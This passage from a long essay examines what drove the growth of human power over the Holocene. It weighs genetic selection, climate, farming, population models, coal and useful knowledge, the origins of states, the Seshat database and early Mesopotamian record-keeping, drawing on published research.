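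Populations also grow up in different conditions, and a difference in scores can't show how they would compare if those conditions were equal. A looser version of the inference holds that because human groups differ genetically and in behavior, some of the genetic differences must explain some of the behavioral ones. The psychologist Turkheimer (2026) calls this scientifically empty in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*.

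Akbari and colleagues' result does not support the ranking. Their method sets aside differences that follow ancestry and looks for a remaining trend over time. The East Asian check applied East Asian estimates to West Eurasian skeletons, so it does not show how the score changed in East Asia. Nobody has yet run the full test there, or in Africa or the Americas. David Reich, the study's senior author, expects that similar pressures acted on some of the same traits in many parts of the world.

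### Could selection have driven the growth?

In 2007, long before this study appeared, Hawks, Gregory Cochran, Henry Harpending and others proposed that human evolution by natural selection had sped up since farming began. More people means more new mutations in each generation, some of them useful, and a new way of life changes which ones are useful. In *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), Cochran and Harpending extended the case to the mind and suggested that biological change helped to drive history. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks takes the new evidence from ancient DNA as confirmation of his group's model.

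It does support them on the general point that selection has been busy. It is less help on minds. The variants that Akbari and colleagues found under strong selection contribute between five and six times as much as expected to differences in blood, immunity and inflammation. They contribute no more than expected to mental and psychiatric traits. (The researchers think selection on the brain was spread over so many variants that few of them stand out.)

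Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation of the growth of power, because the fastest growth came when the measured genetic change had more or less stopped. Morris's index of social development for the West rose about eightfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while the score was rising. Energy use per person then had no net growth for about seventeen centuries. Between 1700 and 2000, only about ten generations, the index rose 22-fold with no sign of a matching rise in the score.

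A delayed effect is possible. If the pace of invention depends on inherited capacity, a population that had become more able by 1 CE might grow faster from then on. We would then expect growth to speed up in the following centuries, but in the West it stalled. The East was ahead on Morris's index in 700 and still ahead in 1700, and states also arose independently in the Americas, so an explanation based on West Eurasian genes would leave out much of the history.

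Gregory Clark proposed a later and faster process. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he used English wills from around 1600 to show that rich men left roughly twice as many surviving children as poor men. There weren't enough high positions for all of these children, so many of their descendants moved down the social scale. Clark argued that they brought habits such as patience and hard work with them, but left open whether they passed these on through upbringing or genes. The wills are good evidence that the rich had more surviving children, but much weaker evidence that the habits were heritable or caused the Industrial Revolution.

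The genetic form of Clark's idea requires genes to have changed quickly. At the average rate in the ancient DNA, the genetic score for intelligence test performance would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations in six hundred years, and the actual rate in recent centuries seems to have been lower. Akbari and colleagues could have missed a burst confined to England, since their test looks for trends shared across a whole region, and they had no score for patience. Still, the scores for income and schooling are the closest test of the genetic form, and they flatten out more than a thousand years too early to support it. This evidence doesn't test the version in which parents taught their children good habits, but that version is about developed ability and culture.

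The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav had set out a slower mechanism in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002). In their model, some parents have as many children as they can, while others have fewer and spend more on each. While most people are poor, the children who had more spent on them earn more and can support larger families, so the second type of parent becomes more common. As this happens, technology improves faster, which makes education more valuable, until nearly everybody invests in their children and the economy takes off. After that, parents who have many children regain the advantage.

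This fits the ancient DNA somewhat better. The scores rose over the millennia of farming, and the reversal in Iceland looks like what the model predicts for a rich society. But the model requires the second type to keep spreading until shortly before the takeoff, and the scores levelled off some 1,800 years before it. A mathematical model can show only that such a process is possible, and a score for years of schooling is a very indirect measure of a preference about how to bring up children.

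The premise that human minds stayed much the same therefore holds only in a weaker form than usual. Inherited capacity may well have changed during the Holocene, by an unknown amount, but the change that geneticists can detect came too slowly and too early to explain most of the growth in power. Some of the causation may even have run the other way. Farming, crowding and new foods changed which genetic variants helped people survive, so if minds changed along with immune systems and metabolism, the way of life people had built was partly the cause.

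## Could climate, farming, population and fuel explain the growth without institutions?

Even if changes in inherited capacity don't explain most of the growth in human power, something other than institutions might, such as a better climate or fossil fuel. Any such factor could replace institutions as the explanation only if it could have produced the growth without relying on them.

### A climate that allowed farming

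People with modern minds lived through at least 30,000 years of the last ice age without farming anywhere. Then, during the Holocene, farming began independently in about ten places, from the Near East to Mexico. This suggests a worldwide cause. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that the cause was climate.

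Ice-age air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. Large areas were very dry, and the climate was erratic. Greenland ice shows warm and cold spells that lasted only a decade or two, and sediments off California show sea temperatures swinging by about 8°C, compared with 2°C in the Holocene. Even today, a country can lose around a tenth of its crops to bad weather. Richerson and colleagues think that floods and droughts that now come once a century may have come once a decade. Nobody could spend generations learning to live on one promising grass if it kept failing or disappearing from the area.

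The Natufians, foragers in the eastern Mediterranean, provide a partial test of the climate explanation. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for over a thousand years, they went back to moving around. After the climate stabilized about 11,600 years ago, their successors domesticated the same plants.

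An older explanation was that foragers filled up the land until hunger forced them to farm. Richerson and colleagues show that this would have happened far earlier than farming began. A population that starts at 1 per cent of what the land can support, and can grow by 1 per cent a year when food is plentiful, reaches 99 per cent of that limit in about 920 years. Foragers must therefore have faced such hunger many times during the ice age.

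Once farming was possible, it was hard to avoid. Farmers can feed more people per square kilometre, so they tend to outnumber neighbouring foragers, who can join them, leave, or fight and probably lose. Farming could therefore spread even where it made people worse off. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a more recent paper, attributes the invention of farming to more seasonal climates, which gave foragers a reason to settle and store food even if they ate less on average.

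Climate explains when farming began much better than it explains what came afterwards. The Holocene climate has been fairly stable throughout, while human power grew slowly for most of the period and then very fast. A good climate also wasn't enough everywhere. Much of western North America resembled the Near East ecologically, yet people there were still foraging when Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues suggest that slow change in social institutions is one of several things that could have delayed farming in such places. For example, women's gathering had to become more important relative to men's hunting, and people had to reorganise their year. For farming to spread, a group also had to be able to hold its land against others. Two of the same researchers, Richerson and Boyd, describe modern societies in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* as organised and regulated by many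 complex institutions, so they evidently don't regard climate as a substitute for institutions.

### Crops, animals and the shape of continents

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) explains why some regions became more powerful than others. He counted 14 large mammals domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 of them from Eurasia. The Americas had only the llama and alpaca, which he counted as one species, and Australia had none. Of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, 32 grew in the Mediterranean zone of western Eurasia. Eurasia also runs mainly from east to west, so crops could spread a long way without having to adapt to a different day length or climate. In the Americas, maize had to adapt as it spread north. Farmers in central Mexico were growing it about 6,200 years ago, but it became a major crop in eastern North America only about 1,100 years ago.

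Some of the power that geography gave people depended very little on institutions. Eurasians had lived for thousands of years among herds and crowds that bred epidemic diseases, and had acquired some resistance to them. Smallpox and measles then killed huge numbers of Native Americans, often before any European army reached them.

But most of Diamond's explanation depends on institutions. Surplus food mattered because it could feed officials, soldiers and craftsmen, and somebody had to collect and distribute it. Geography also can't easily explain reversals within Eurasia. The Near East had the best crops and farmed first, but Britain, which had to import both the crops and the animals, was the first to industrialise.

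### More people, more ideas

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model in which growth can speed up for hundreds of thousands of years with no change in either minds or institutions. Total output Y depends on technology A and population p:

Y = A p^α

He treats land as fixed, and α is less than 1, so adding people lowers output per person, A p^(α−1).

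He then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where income equals ȳ:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income. If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more people, because 1.1 cubed is about 1.33.

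The last assumption concerns ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, and each person has the same chance of making one. Twice as many people will then have twice as many ideas:

growth rate of A = g p

Here g is the average person's inventiveness. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = g p / (1−α)

A population twice as large grows twice as fast, which is Roodman's accelerating curve with b equal to 1. In a fuller version of the model, incomes slowly rise and people eventually choose to have fewer children, which ends the acceleration.

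World population broadly follows this pattern. It grew by about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, 0.07 per cent from 1 CE to 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, Kremer found that growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each extra billion people. The early figures are informed guesses of the kind Garfinkel distrusted, but the relationship also holds in the data after 200 BCE.

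The Malthusian assumption also has good support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before the industrial era and found that better land and technology had led to denser populations, with no clear effect on income. The long stall in Western energy use per person after 1 CE is therefore consistent with the model, because people could have responded to better technology by having more children.

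The first millennium CE is a bigger problem for Kremer's model. In the figures he uses, population rose from 50 to 170 million in the thousand years before 1 CE, or about 0.12 per cent a year. In the next thousand years it rose only to 265 million, or about 0.04 per cent a year. Under the model, growth should have sped up, since there were far more people to have ideas. Kremer treats such setbacks as shocks that average out over very long periods.

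### The landmasses that the sea cut off

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice melted, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and people on either side had almost no contact until about 1500. If population drives invention, the larger landmasses, which presumably began with more people, should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. He set the model to match the Old World's density in 1500 and calculated what it implied for the others:

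| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World came first, then the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia with its foragers, then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, and the chance for five would be 1 in 120.

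The model fits the exact densities less well. The Americas had about six times as many people as it predicts, and to match the Old World, g/(1−α) had to be about six times the value estimated from the population data. Kremer suggests several reasons, including that sub-Saharan Africa was nearly a separate region and that the assumed starting population may have been too low.

A more basic difficulty is that the larger landmasses also had more species to domesticate. Diamond's theory therefore predicts much the same order, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the Old World led because it had more inventors or because it had horses, cattle and wheat. Four or five cases are too few to settle it, but they do make it hard to believe that technology improves at the same pace regardless of a landmass's size.

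Institutions enter the model through g. Kremer says that economic and political institutions affect how inventive people are, and that the resulting differences may matter more than population over short periods or between countries. He points out that Belgium is rich because it has the skills and social institutions to use technology that other people invented. Jones (1999) built a related model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* and found that the feedback between population and ideas did not account for the whole modern takeoff. In his simulation, arguably the most important factor was an increase in the share of output that inventors received, which depends on institutions such as property rights.

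The value of g also depends on how clever people are, and doubling g would double the growth rate at any given population. So Kremer's model allows power to grow without individuals getting smarter, but it counts against the claim that intelligence made no difference to the pace of growth.

### Collective brains

In Kremer's basic model, a small population invents slowly but never forgets anything. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that small populations can also lose skills. His proposal is part of a broader idea, called the collective brain, that a population's size and connectedness determine how fast it invents and how much it retains.

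Suppose that everybody in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies fall short, by a typical amount a. But copies vary, with a spread b, and occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher through luck or a useful mistake. A large population has more chances of producing such a learner. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

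so it holds steady or rises only if N is at least e^(a/b − 0.577). An easy skill, for which a is 5 times b, needs about 80 learners. A harder one, for which a is 9 times b, needs about 4,500. Tasmania had somewhere between 1,200 and 5,000 people when Europeans arrived, and Henrich argued that its isolation explained why the Tasmanians had lost some of their ancestors' technology.

Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for this effect in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of European contact and counted the working parts in each tool. The science writer Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing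 Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 groups of farmers and herders, where population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in their total parts.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the whole approach. Children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents, and population size has no effect in simulations where learners do the same. People can also make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, had already shown that population matters much less if complexity is defined as how much a technology's parts depend on one another, rather than how hard the technology is to copy.

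The Tasmanian evidence is also weaker than it looks. Vaesen and colleagues say that the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up are bone points, which they stopped making about 4,000 years ago. The points were made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept producing baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. This seriously weakens Henrich's explanation but weakens Kremer's less, because Kremer's requires only that Tasmanians invented things more slowly than people elsewhere.

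Vaesen and colleagues found that, of eight studies that also considered other causes, such as the risk of running out of food, only two supported an effect of population size. One was Kline and Boyd's study of ten island groups. Its defenders can reply that continental populations make a poor test, because a small group may learn from its neighbours and researchers often don't know how much contact the groups had. The number of learners is clearer on islands, but ten island groups is a small sample.

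Experiments haven't resolved the disagreement. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes make tools in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving the skills involved. *Complexity and technological evolution* cautions that such experiments concern keeping a technology, not making it more complex. In a paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over successive generations of learners when each learner saw one earlier person's plane. They did not improve when learners saw two or four people's planes, perhaps because the learners had too much to remember. A short laboratory task may be a poor guide to a craft that people practise for years, but this one shows that more examples help only if learners can use them.

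Population size probably matters, though less reliably than Henrich's model implies. Larger societies tend to have specialists, and neither of the two favourable studies separated the effect of specialists from that of the number of learners. The effect of population also depends on connectedness, because a million people can build on one another's ideas only if they can travel, trade and share what they know, and institutions partly determine whether they can.

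### Coal and useful knowledge

The world's population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, almost entirely without coal. Fossil fuel is a much stronger candidate for explaining the growth after 1700. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that every earlier economy was limited by what plants could capture from the sun each year. Fields, pasture and woodland competed for the same land, so even a well-governed country could not keep increasing its food, fodder and fuel together. Coal greatly eased that limit by supplying energy that plants had stored millions of years before. Wrigley estimated that by about 1815 Britain would have needed 15 million acres of woodland, more than a quarter of the island, to replace its coal.

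Kenneth Pomeranz challenged institutional explanations directly in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, had living standards and markets comparable to England's until late in the eighteenth century, and that England's advantages were accessible coal and American land. England's flooded mines made even very inefficient steam pumps worth building, while China's main coal deposits were far from the delta and mostly dry. By 1830, Britain would have needed some 23 million acres of pasture to replace its American cotton with wool. Later income estimates by Stephen Broadberry and others suggest that the delta fell behind earlier than Pomeranz thought, so England may have had other advantages before coal became decisive.

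The use of American land also depended on brutal institutions. Europeans had taken the land by conquest, and enslaved people grew the cotton. Coal had lain under both countries throughout the Holocene, and people in both had burned it for centuries without industrialising. The knowledge of how to power machines with its heat was new.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, put useful knowledge at the centre of his explanation, by which he means knowing both how to do something and why it works. A technique that nobody understands can be valuable but is hard to improve. People were canning food by about 1810, half a century before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes explained why it kept. Mokyr argued that earlier bursts of invention died out because people knew too little about why their techniques worked. From the seventeenth century, European scholars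 and craftsmen exchanged much more of both kinds of knowledge, and each kind began to improve the other.

This explanation is a strong alternative to the view that institutions directly caused the growth, since a steam engine runs on the same principles under any constitution. But Mokyr also had to explain why the exchange flourished in Europe at that time. He pointed to printers, postal services and scientific societies, and to the rivalry between states, which let thinkers persecuted by one ruler find protection under another.

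## What did states add?

The state is the most obvious candidate for an institution that multiplied human power, because it can set thousands of people to work on one purpose. Researchers disagree about what counts as a state, and *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) describes several definitions. Some scholars count any regional society of a few hundred thousand people. Others require at least three levels of administration above the village, or specialised officials. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence, which many early rulers never achieved or even sought. For most purposes, it is enough to think of a state as a central government that can tax and command people across a territory.

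### Many farmers, one army

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how a state gets its strength. A household of five people farms three hectares and harvests 700 kilograms of grain from each, or 2,100 kilograms. It sets aside 500 for seed and spoilage and eats 1,200. That leaves 400, of which a tax of one tenth of the harvest takes 210.

A soldier eats about 250 kilograms of grain a year, but he also needs weapons, clothes, transport and people to supply him. If all this is equivalent to 1,000 kilograms of grain, it takes five households, or 25 people, to support one soldier. A kingdom of a million people could then keep 40,000 soldiers, or 20,000 (one for every 50 people) if half the tax goes to officials, priests and craftsmen. Rome had 250,000 soldiers in the 30s BCE, or about one for every 200 people if it ruled 50 million.

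Suppose the same million people lived in 4,000 independent villages, each able to send 50 fighters. Together they would have 200,000, ten times as many as the king. But the king can send 20,000 men against one village at a time. To beat him, the villages would have to agree on a commander, feed their men far from home and trust one another not to leave at harvest time. A state has already solved these problems, so it can win with fewer fighters, though they are no cleverer than the villagers.

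It can use labour in the same way. If each household owes one worker for 30 days a year, the king gets six million days of work, as much as 20,000 people working 300 days each. He can use it to build canals, roads or walls that no village could. His courts can also punish cheats and thieves, which makes it safer to deal with strangers.

### Where the first states came from

States arose independently in about half a dozen places, including Mesopotamia, Egypt, northern China, Mexico and the Andes. The sea had long since cut the Americas off from Eurasia, so neither a single invention nor a single genetic change during the Holocene can explain them all. People therefore had the necessary mental abilities before they had states, unless those abilities evolved several times.

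Farming was not enough to produce large states either. In a 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. The first state of at least 100,000 square kilometres usually appeared about two thousand years after farming arrived, and 23 per cent of the regions had produced no such state by 1500 CE.

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro (1970) argued that states formed where geography trapped people. In the Amazon forest, the losers of a war could move away and clear new land. In a narrow Peruvian valley between desert and mountains, they had nowhere comparable to go, so they stayed and paid tribute. Carneiro called this confinement circumscription. Winning villages grew into chiefdoms, which fought one another until one ruled the valley.

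*The Origins of States*, a blog post, describes a test by David Schönholzer and Pieter François. They compared how much food each patch of land could produce with the average for the land around it. States were much more likely to form where the gap was large, as in the Nile valley and the Basin of Mexico, than where it was small, as in the American Midwest. This fits Carneiro's theory, but a fertile valley surrounded by poor land also attracts settlers and raiders, so the pattern doesn't show that states formed because defeated people had nowhere to go. Carneiro later proposed a model of how simple chiefdoms could form without conquest, and Zinkina and colleagues conclude in *Circumscription Theory* that the model doesn't need circumscription at all.

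In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist Scott claimed that many states have depended on grain, but none on cassava, yams or potatoes. Grain ripens above ground at a predictable time, keeps for long periods and packs a lot of food into little weight, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry his share away. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until somebody wants it and rots soon after harvest.

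Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, built on this to challenge the usual view that farming first produced a surplus, which then supported rulers. They argue that people would have used extra food to raise more children, as they presumably did when hunting improved. In their account, rulers appeared where they could seize food, and their taxes created the surplus.

Rulers may have made their subjects grow grain, so a correlation between grain and states would not show that grain led to states. Mayshar and colleagues therefore predicted who would grow grain from how much better cereals would do than roots in the local climate. They applied this to 1,248 societies, most of which ethnographers had described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Growing grain led to more levels of government, while more productive land did not. Farmers who relied on roots had about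 as little hierarchy as people who didn't farm.

Mayshar and colleagues also used a natural experiment. After 1492, maize, potatoes and cassava reached the Old World, and Old World crops reached the Americas. In the territories of 159 modern countries, hierarchy increased where the new crops gave cereals a bigger advantage over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive. The effects of cereal advantage and land productivity are hard to separate, since the correlation between the two across the world is just under 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't identify the mechanism. Stored grain might have encouraged states by attracting bandits, by supporting trade or by requiring shared granaries.

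The newest test mostly supports their view. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages, so that closely related cultures would not count as separate cases and a model could estimate whether grain growing or statehood usually came first. Grain was the main crop in 84 per cent of the states and 52 per cent of the other societies. The estimated rate at which societies became states was above zero if they grew grain and zero if they did not.

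Fourteen of the states in the sample did not rely on grain, contrary to Scott's claim. Most of them were small states in tropical Africa. A model in which societies without grain never become states can account for these cases only if they grew grain when they became states and gave it up later, which seems doubtful. Within the large African language family that contains most of them, Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and statehood. Grain probably made states easier to build, but it wasn't necessary.

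### Service or protection racket?

These theories leave open whether the first subjects got anything in return. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, studied this question in southern Iraq, where the Tigris and Euphrates have suddenly changed course six times since 5000 BCE. When a river moved away, farmers who had irrigated their own fields from it needed a shared canal, and their land was worth less to anyone seeking to seize its harvest. Places that lost their river became more likely to have a state, build canals and pay tribute. If states began as plunder, they should have been less likely to form in those places.

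Allen and colleagues conclude that the first governments coordinated extended households to provide something they all needed. Their evidence is good because the farmers didn't choose when the river moved, but it doesn't show that the arrangement stayed fair. People who control the only canal can charge a great deal for water, so the tribute could have been either a fair contribution or an excessive charge.

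Scott emphasised coercion, arguing that early states depended on captives and forced labour and had constant trouble keeping their subjects from leaving. The anthropologist Gilman (2018), in *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, a review of Scott's book, likewise argues that the state was founded on the tribute a strongman could demand, rather than on war.

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave war a much bigger part. He argued that European rulers of the past thousand years needed money to fight, so they built offices to assess and collect taxes. These offices outlasted each war and made the next one easier to pay for. Rulers who didn't build them tended to lose their territory to those who did. Tilly's theory explains why states grew stronger better than it explains why the first ones formed, since it starts with rulers who already had subjects to tax.

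### How Seshat codes a society

Seshat, a database of past societies, lets researchers test such ideas on many cases at once. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues used it to ask whether societies grow more complex in similar ways. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each, one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. Each place is roughly 100 kilometres across. At hundred-year intervals from the start of farming to 1800 or 1900, research assistants recorded which polity controlled each place. A polity is an independent political unit, which could be a single village or an empire.

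That produced 414 polities. The assistants coded 51 facts about each, such as its population, its levels of officials, and whether it had professional soldiers, courts, roads, written records or coins. Historians and archaeologists who specialised in the region checked the answers. The researchers combined the 51 facts into nine characteristics, and found that a single scale, running from simple to complex, captured 77.2 per cent of the variation. (They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that best preserves the differences between cases.)

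The pattern was similar across much of the world. The researchers worked out how the nine characteristics were related outside North America, then used those relationships to predict the North American societies. Their predictions typically scored 0.91 out of 1, but the score was 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had only eight polities to predict.

Turchin and colleagues concede that the coding requires many subjective judgements, and they publish the reasons for their codes so that others can challenge them. About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were missing, mostly for small and early societies, and the team filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values. Missing data later became central to a dispute about Seshat's work on religion.

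The result also depends on which facts are chosen. Large states need officials, roads and records, so a list made up mostly of these will tend to produce one scale with large states at the top. The Aranda of Australia would earn no points for their very intricate rules about who could marry whom. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) analysed 271 societies from a version of the same database and found two clearly separate groups, with five smaller ones inside them, which suggests that few societies stayed in the middle of the scale for long.

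### War and farming

The 2022 study tested 17 possible causes of societies growing larger, adding levels of hierarchy and developing more specialised governments. It covered 373 societies in 35 places and tested the causes in more than 100,000 combinations, checking whether conditions in one century predicted these three outcomes in the next.

Farming and war were the only consistent predictors. More productive farming and a longer history of farming both helped. Better military technology, used as a proxy for the intensity of war, predicted more hierarchy and more specialised government. The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three outcomes. Irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, public works and grain had no consistent effect.

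For size, the best equation was

next S = 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C − 0.24

S combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. Each extra point means roughly ten times as many people, so a score of 6 means about a million people. A is farm output in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and C rises from 0 to 2 when both iron and cavalry arrive.

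For a region that has farmed for 4,000 years and harvests one tonne per hectare, the published coefficients imply that S settles at about 4.7 (some 50,000 people) without iron or cavalry, and at about 6.1 (more than a million) with both. Over half of that rise in S comes within three centuries. These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded, but the delay resembles the historical one. The largest Eurasian empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached their part of the continent.

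Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented cavalry, so big states did not cause its invention. A more serious objection is that we may be crediting iron and cavalry with the effects of other things that spread across Eurasia in the same centuries. Turchin and colleagues point out that iron also made better farm tools. They say that the database needs many more societies from Africa and the Americas, and that it leaves out regions where fishing peoples built large hierarchies.

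Hawaii is a clearer case. When James Cook arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. Kamehameha, who ruled one of these chiefdoms, used Western weapons to unite the whole archipelago soon after they became available. This happened far too quickly for a change in people's inherited capacity to explain it.

The results on grain and irrigation may differ from those of the studies by Mayshar and Allen and their colleagues because they address different questions. A canal could have led to the first government in a district of Iraq without helping to explain why some states later became empires. Seshat also records grain and irrigation only as present or absent, which hides the differences that the other studies used.

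### Who became more powerful?

States made some people more powerful than others. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), a study of the origins of the state, notes that on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, large parts of the world had never seen a state official, and that Eurasian states went on to conquer and often exterminate the people who lived there. It also repeats Scott's claim that most people lived outside states until about the seventeenth century. That is hard to believe if we count everyone a state claimed to rule, since Han China recorded nearly 60 million people in 2 CE and Rome ruled perhaps 50 million, together around half of humanity. The claim is more plausible if we count only the people whom officials actually governed as living in states.

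It is less obvious that states made humanity as a whole more powerful. Kremer's population model, in which people have more children until income falls back to a fixed level, shows why. Suppose that a new state takes a tenth of the harvest and gives nothing back. Each farmer must now produce more to live as before, which requires fewer farmers on the same land. With α equal to two thirds, the number of farmers falls to 0.9³, or 73 per cent of the old population. The tax feeds soldiers and officials equal to another 8 per cent. The total population is therefore 19 per cent smaller, but a tenth of it now works for the ruler.

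A state can reverse the loss by making farming more productive. In the same model, the population returns to its old level if canals or protection from bandits raise productivity by a little over 7 per cent, and any further rise is a gain for the species. In Mayshar and colleagues' own model, farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than among bandits, because the ruler can commit to a limited tax and employs no more tax collectors than there would otherwise be thieves.

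Some evidence suggests that states raised farm output. In Opie and Atkinson's model, societies that already had a state took up intensive farming, which uses methods such as irrigation and fertiliser, at six times the rate of those that didn't. States were also much less likely to abandon it. The 2022 Seshat study found that more specialised government predicted higher farm output later, though not strongly. So states probably increased the number of people the land could feed, and so humanity's total power.

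More food did not necessarily mean better lives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarises Scott's view that farmers suffered from disease, war and conscription into dangerous work, while foragers who survived childhood usually reached old age. Skeletons partly support this. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies from many regions, most of which found worse health among farmers than among earlier foragers. But these studies mainly measure the effect of farming, which began thousands of years before most states. Bones can also be misleading, because a disease may damage the skeletons of people who survive it for years but leaves no trace in those it kills quickly.

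The evidence about freedom is more direct. Hammurabi's laws, from Babylon in the eighteenth century BCE, set the death penalty for helping a slave to escape. This implies that people were running away, though it doesn't show how many free farmers also wanted to leave. Wealth usually became more unequal as political hierarchies grew, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. War may not have become more or less merciful. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no relationship between their complexity and how indiscriminately they killed wartime enemies.

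Still, states ruled much of the West throughout the long period when its energy use per person barely grew. They could combine the power of millions of people long before anyone found a way to give each person much more.

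## What did writing and record-keeping change?

A state that collects grain has to know who has paid and how much is in the store. A band of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of people who might owe each other something, and everybody can keep rough track from memory. The city of Uruk, in southern Iraq, had perhaps 40,000 people by about 3300 BCE, or 800 million pairs. If they all dealt with one central storehouse, it would need only 40,000 accounts, but that is still too many for anyone to remember. The oldest known writing comes from Uruk, and nearly all of it is bookkeeping.

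### From clay counters to tablets

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, in *Tokens and Writing*, traces writing back to small clay cones, balls, disks and other shapes that people in the Near East made from about 7500 BCE. She thinks each shape was a counter for a particular thing. A tetrahedron stood for a unit of labour and a cone for a measure of grain, so five measures of grain took five cones. By about 3300 BCE, officials were sealing sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls and pressing marks on the outside to show what was inside. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, so the ball could become a flat tablet. In her view, people had abstract numbers only after this, with one sign for "five" and another for "grain". She also argues that more elaborate tokens turned into the written signs for sheep, cloth and other goods.

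The last part of this theory faces serious problems. Zimansky (1993), reviewing the book in which she published her catalogue of tokens, entered the catalogue into a database and found that 58 per cent of the varieties she distinguished appeared once or not at all. Her token for "sheep", a disk marked with a cross, was one of her most convincing matches because it closely resembles the later sign. But the catalogue had only 15 of them from several thousand years, in a region where people kept many records of sheep, compared with 136 of the token she linked to a day's work. Almost none of the elaborate kinds had been found inside a clay ball. Zimansky thought it more likely that different people at different times had used the few shapes that are easy to make in clay for whatever they liked.

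The part about numbers has held up better. The Assyriologist Robert Englund writes in *Accounting in proto-cuneiform* that the marks on the clay balls match the number signs on the first tablets in both shape and context. (Proto-cuneiform is the earliest Mesopotamian script.) He concludes that at least some of the simple tokens were forerunners of writing. Piotr Michalowski, whose objections Buccellati (2005) summarises, agrees that the inventors drew on older ways of recording things, but thinks they produced something completely new during a period of very fast political change. These views are compatible if the number signs had a long history and most of the signs for words did not.

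More than 99 per cent of the earliest tablets are administrative records, and the rest are lists of words. Specialists still can't prove which language the scribes spoke, because the tablets mostly record numbers, goods and names and contain little grammar.

### How an account works

Englund describes a tablet from the town of Jemdet Nasr, written between about 3200 and 3000 BCE, that shows how much a scribe could record on one piece of clay. The first column on the front lists quantities of flour and several types of bread, each with the amount of grain needed to make it. Jars of beer follow, also with their grain. Below a double line, the scribe listed animals, butter, cloth, fish and strings of dried fruit, apparently copied from different records. Further signs identify the transaction as rations and give the office responsible and the period covered. On the back, the scribe added up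 the goods and gave a grand total for the grain.

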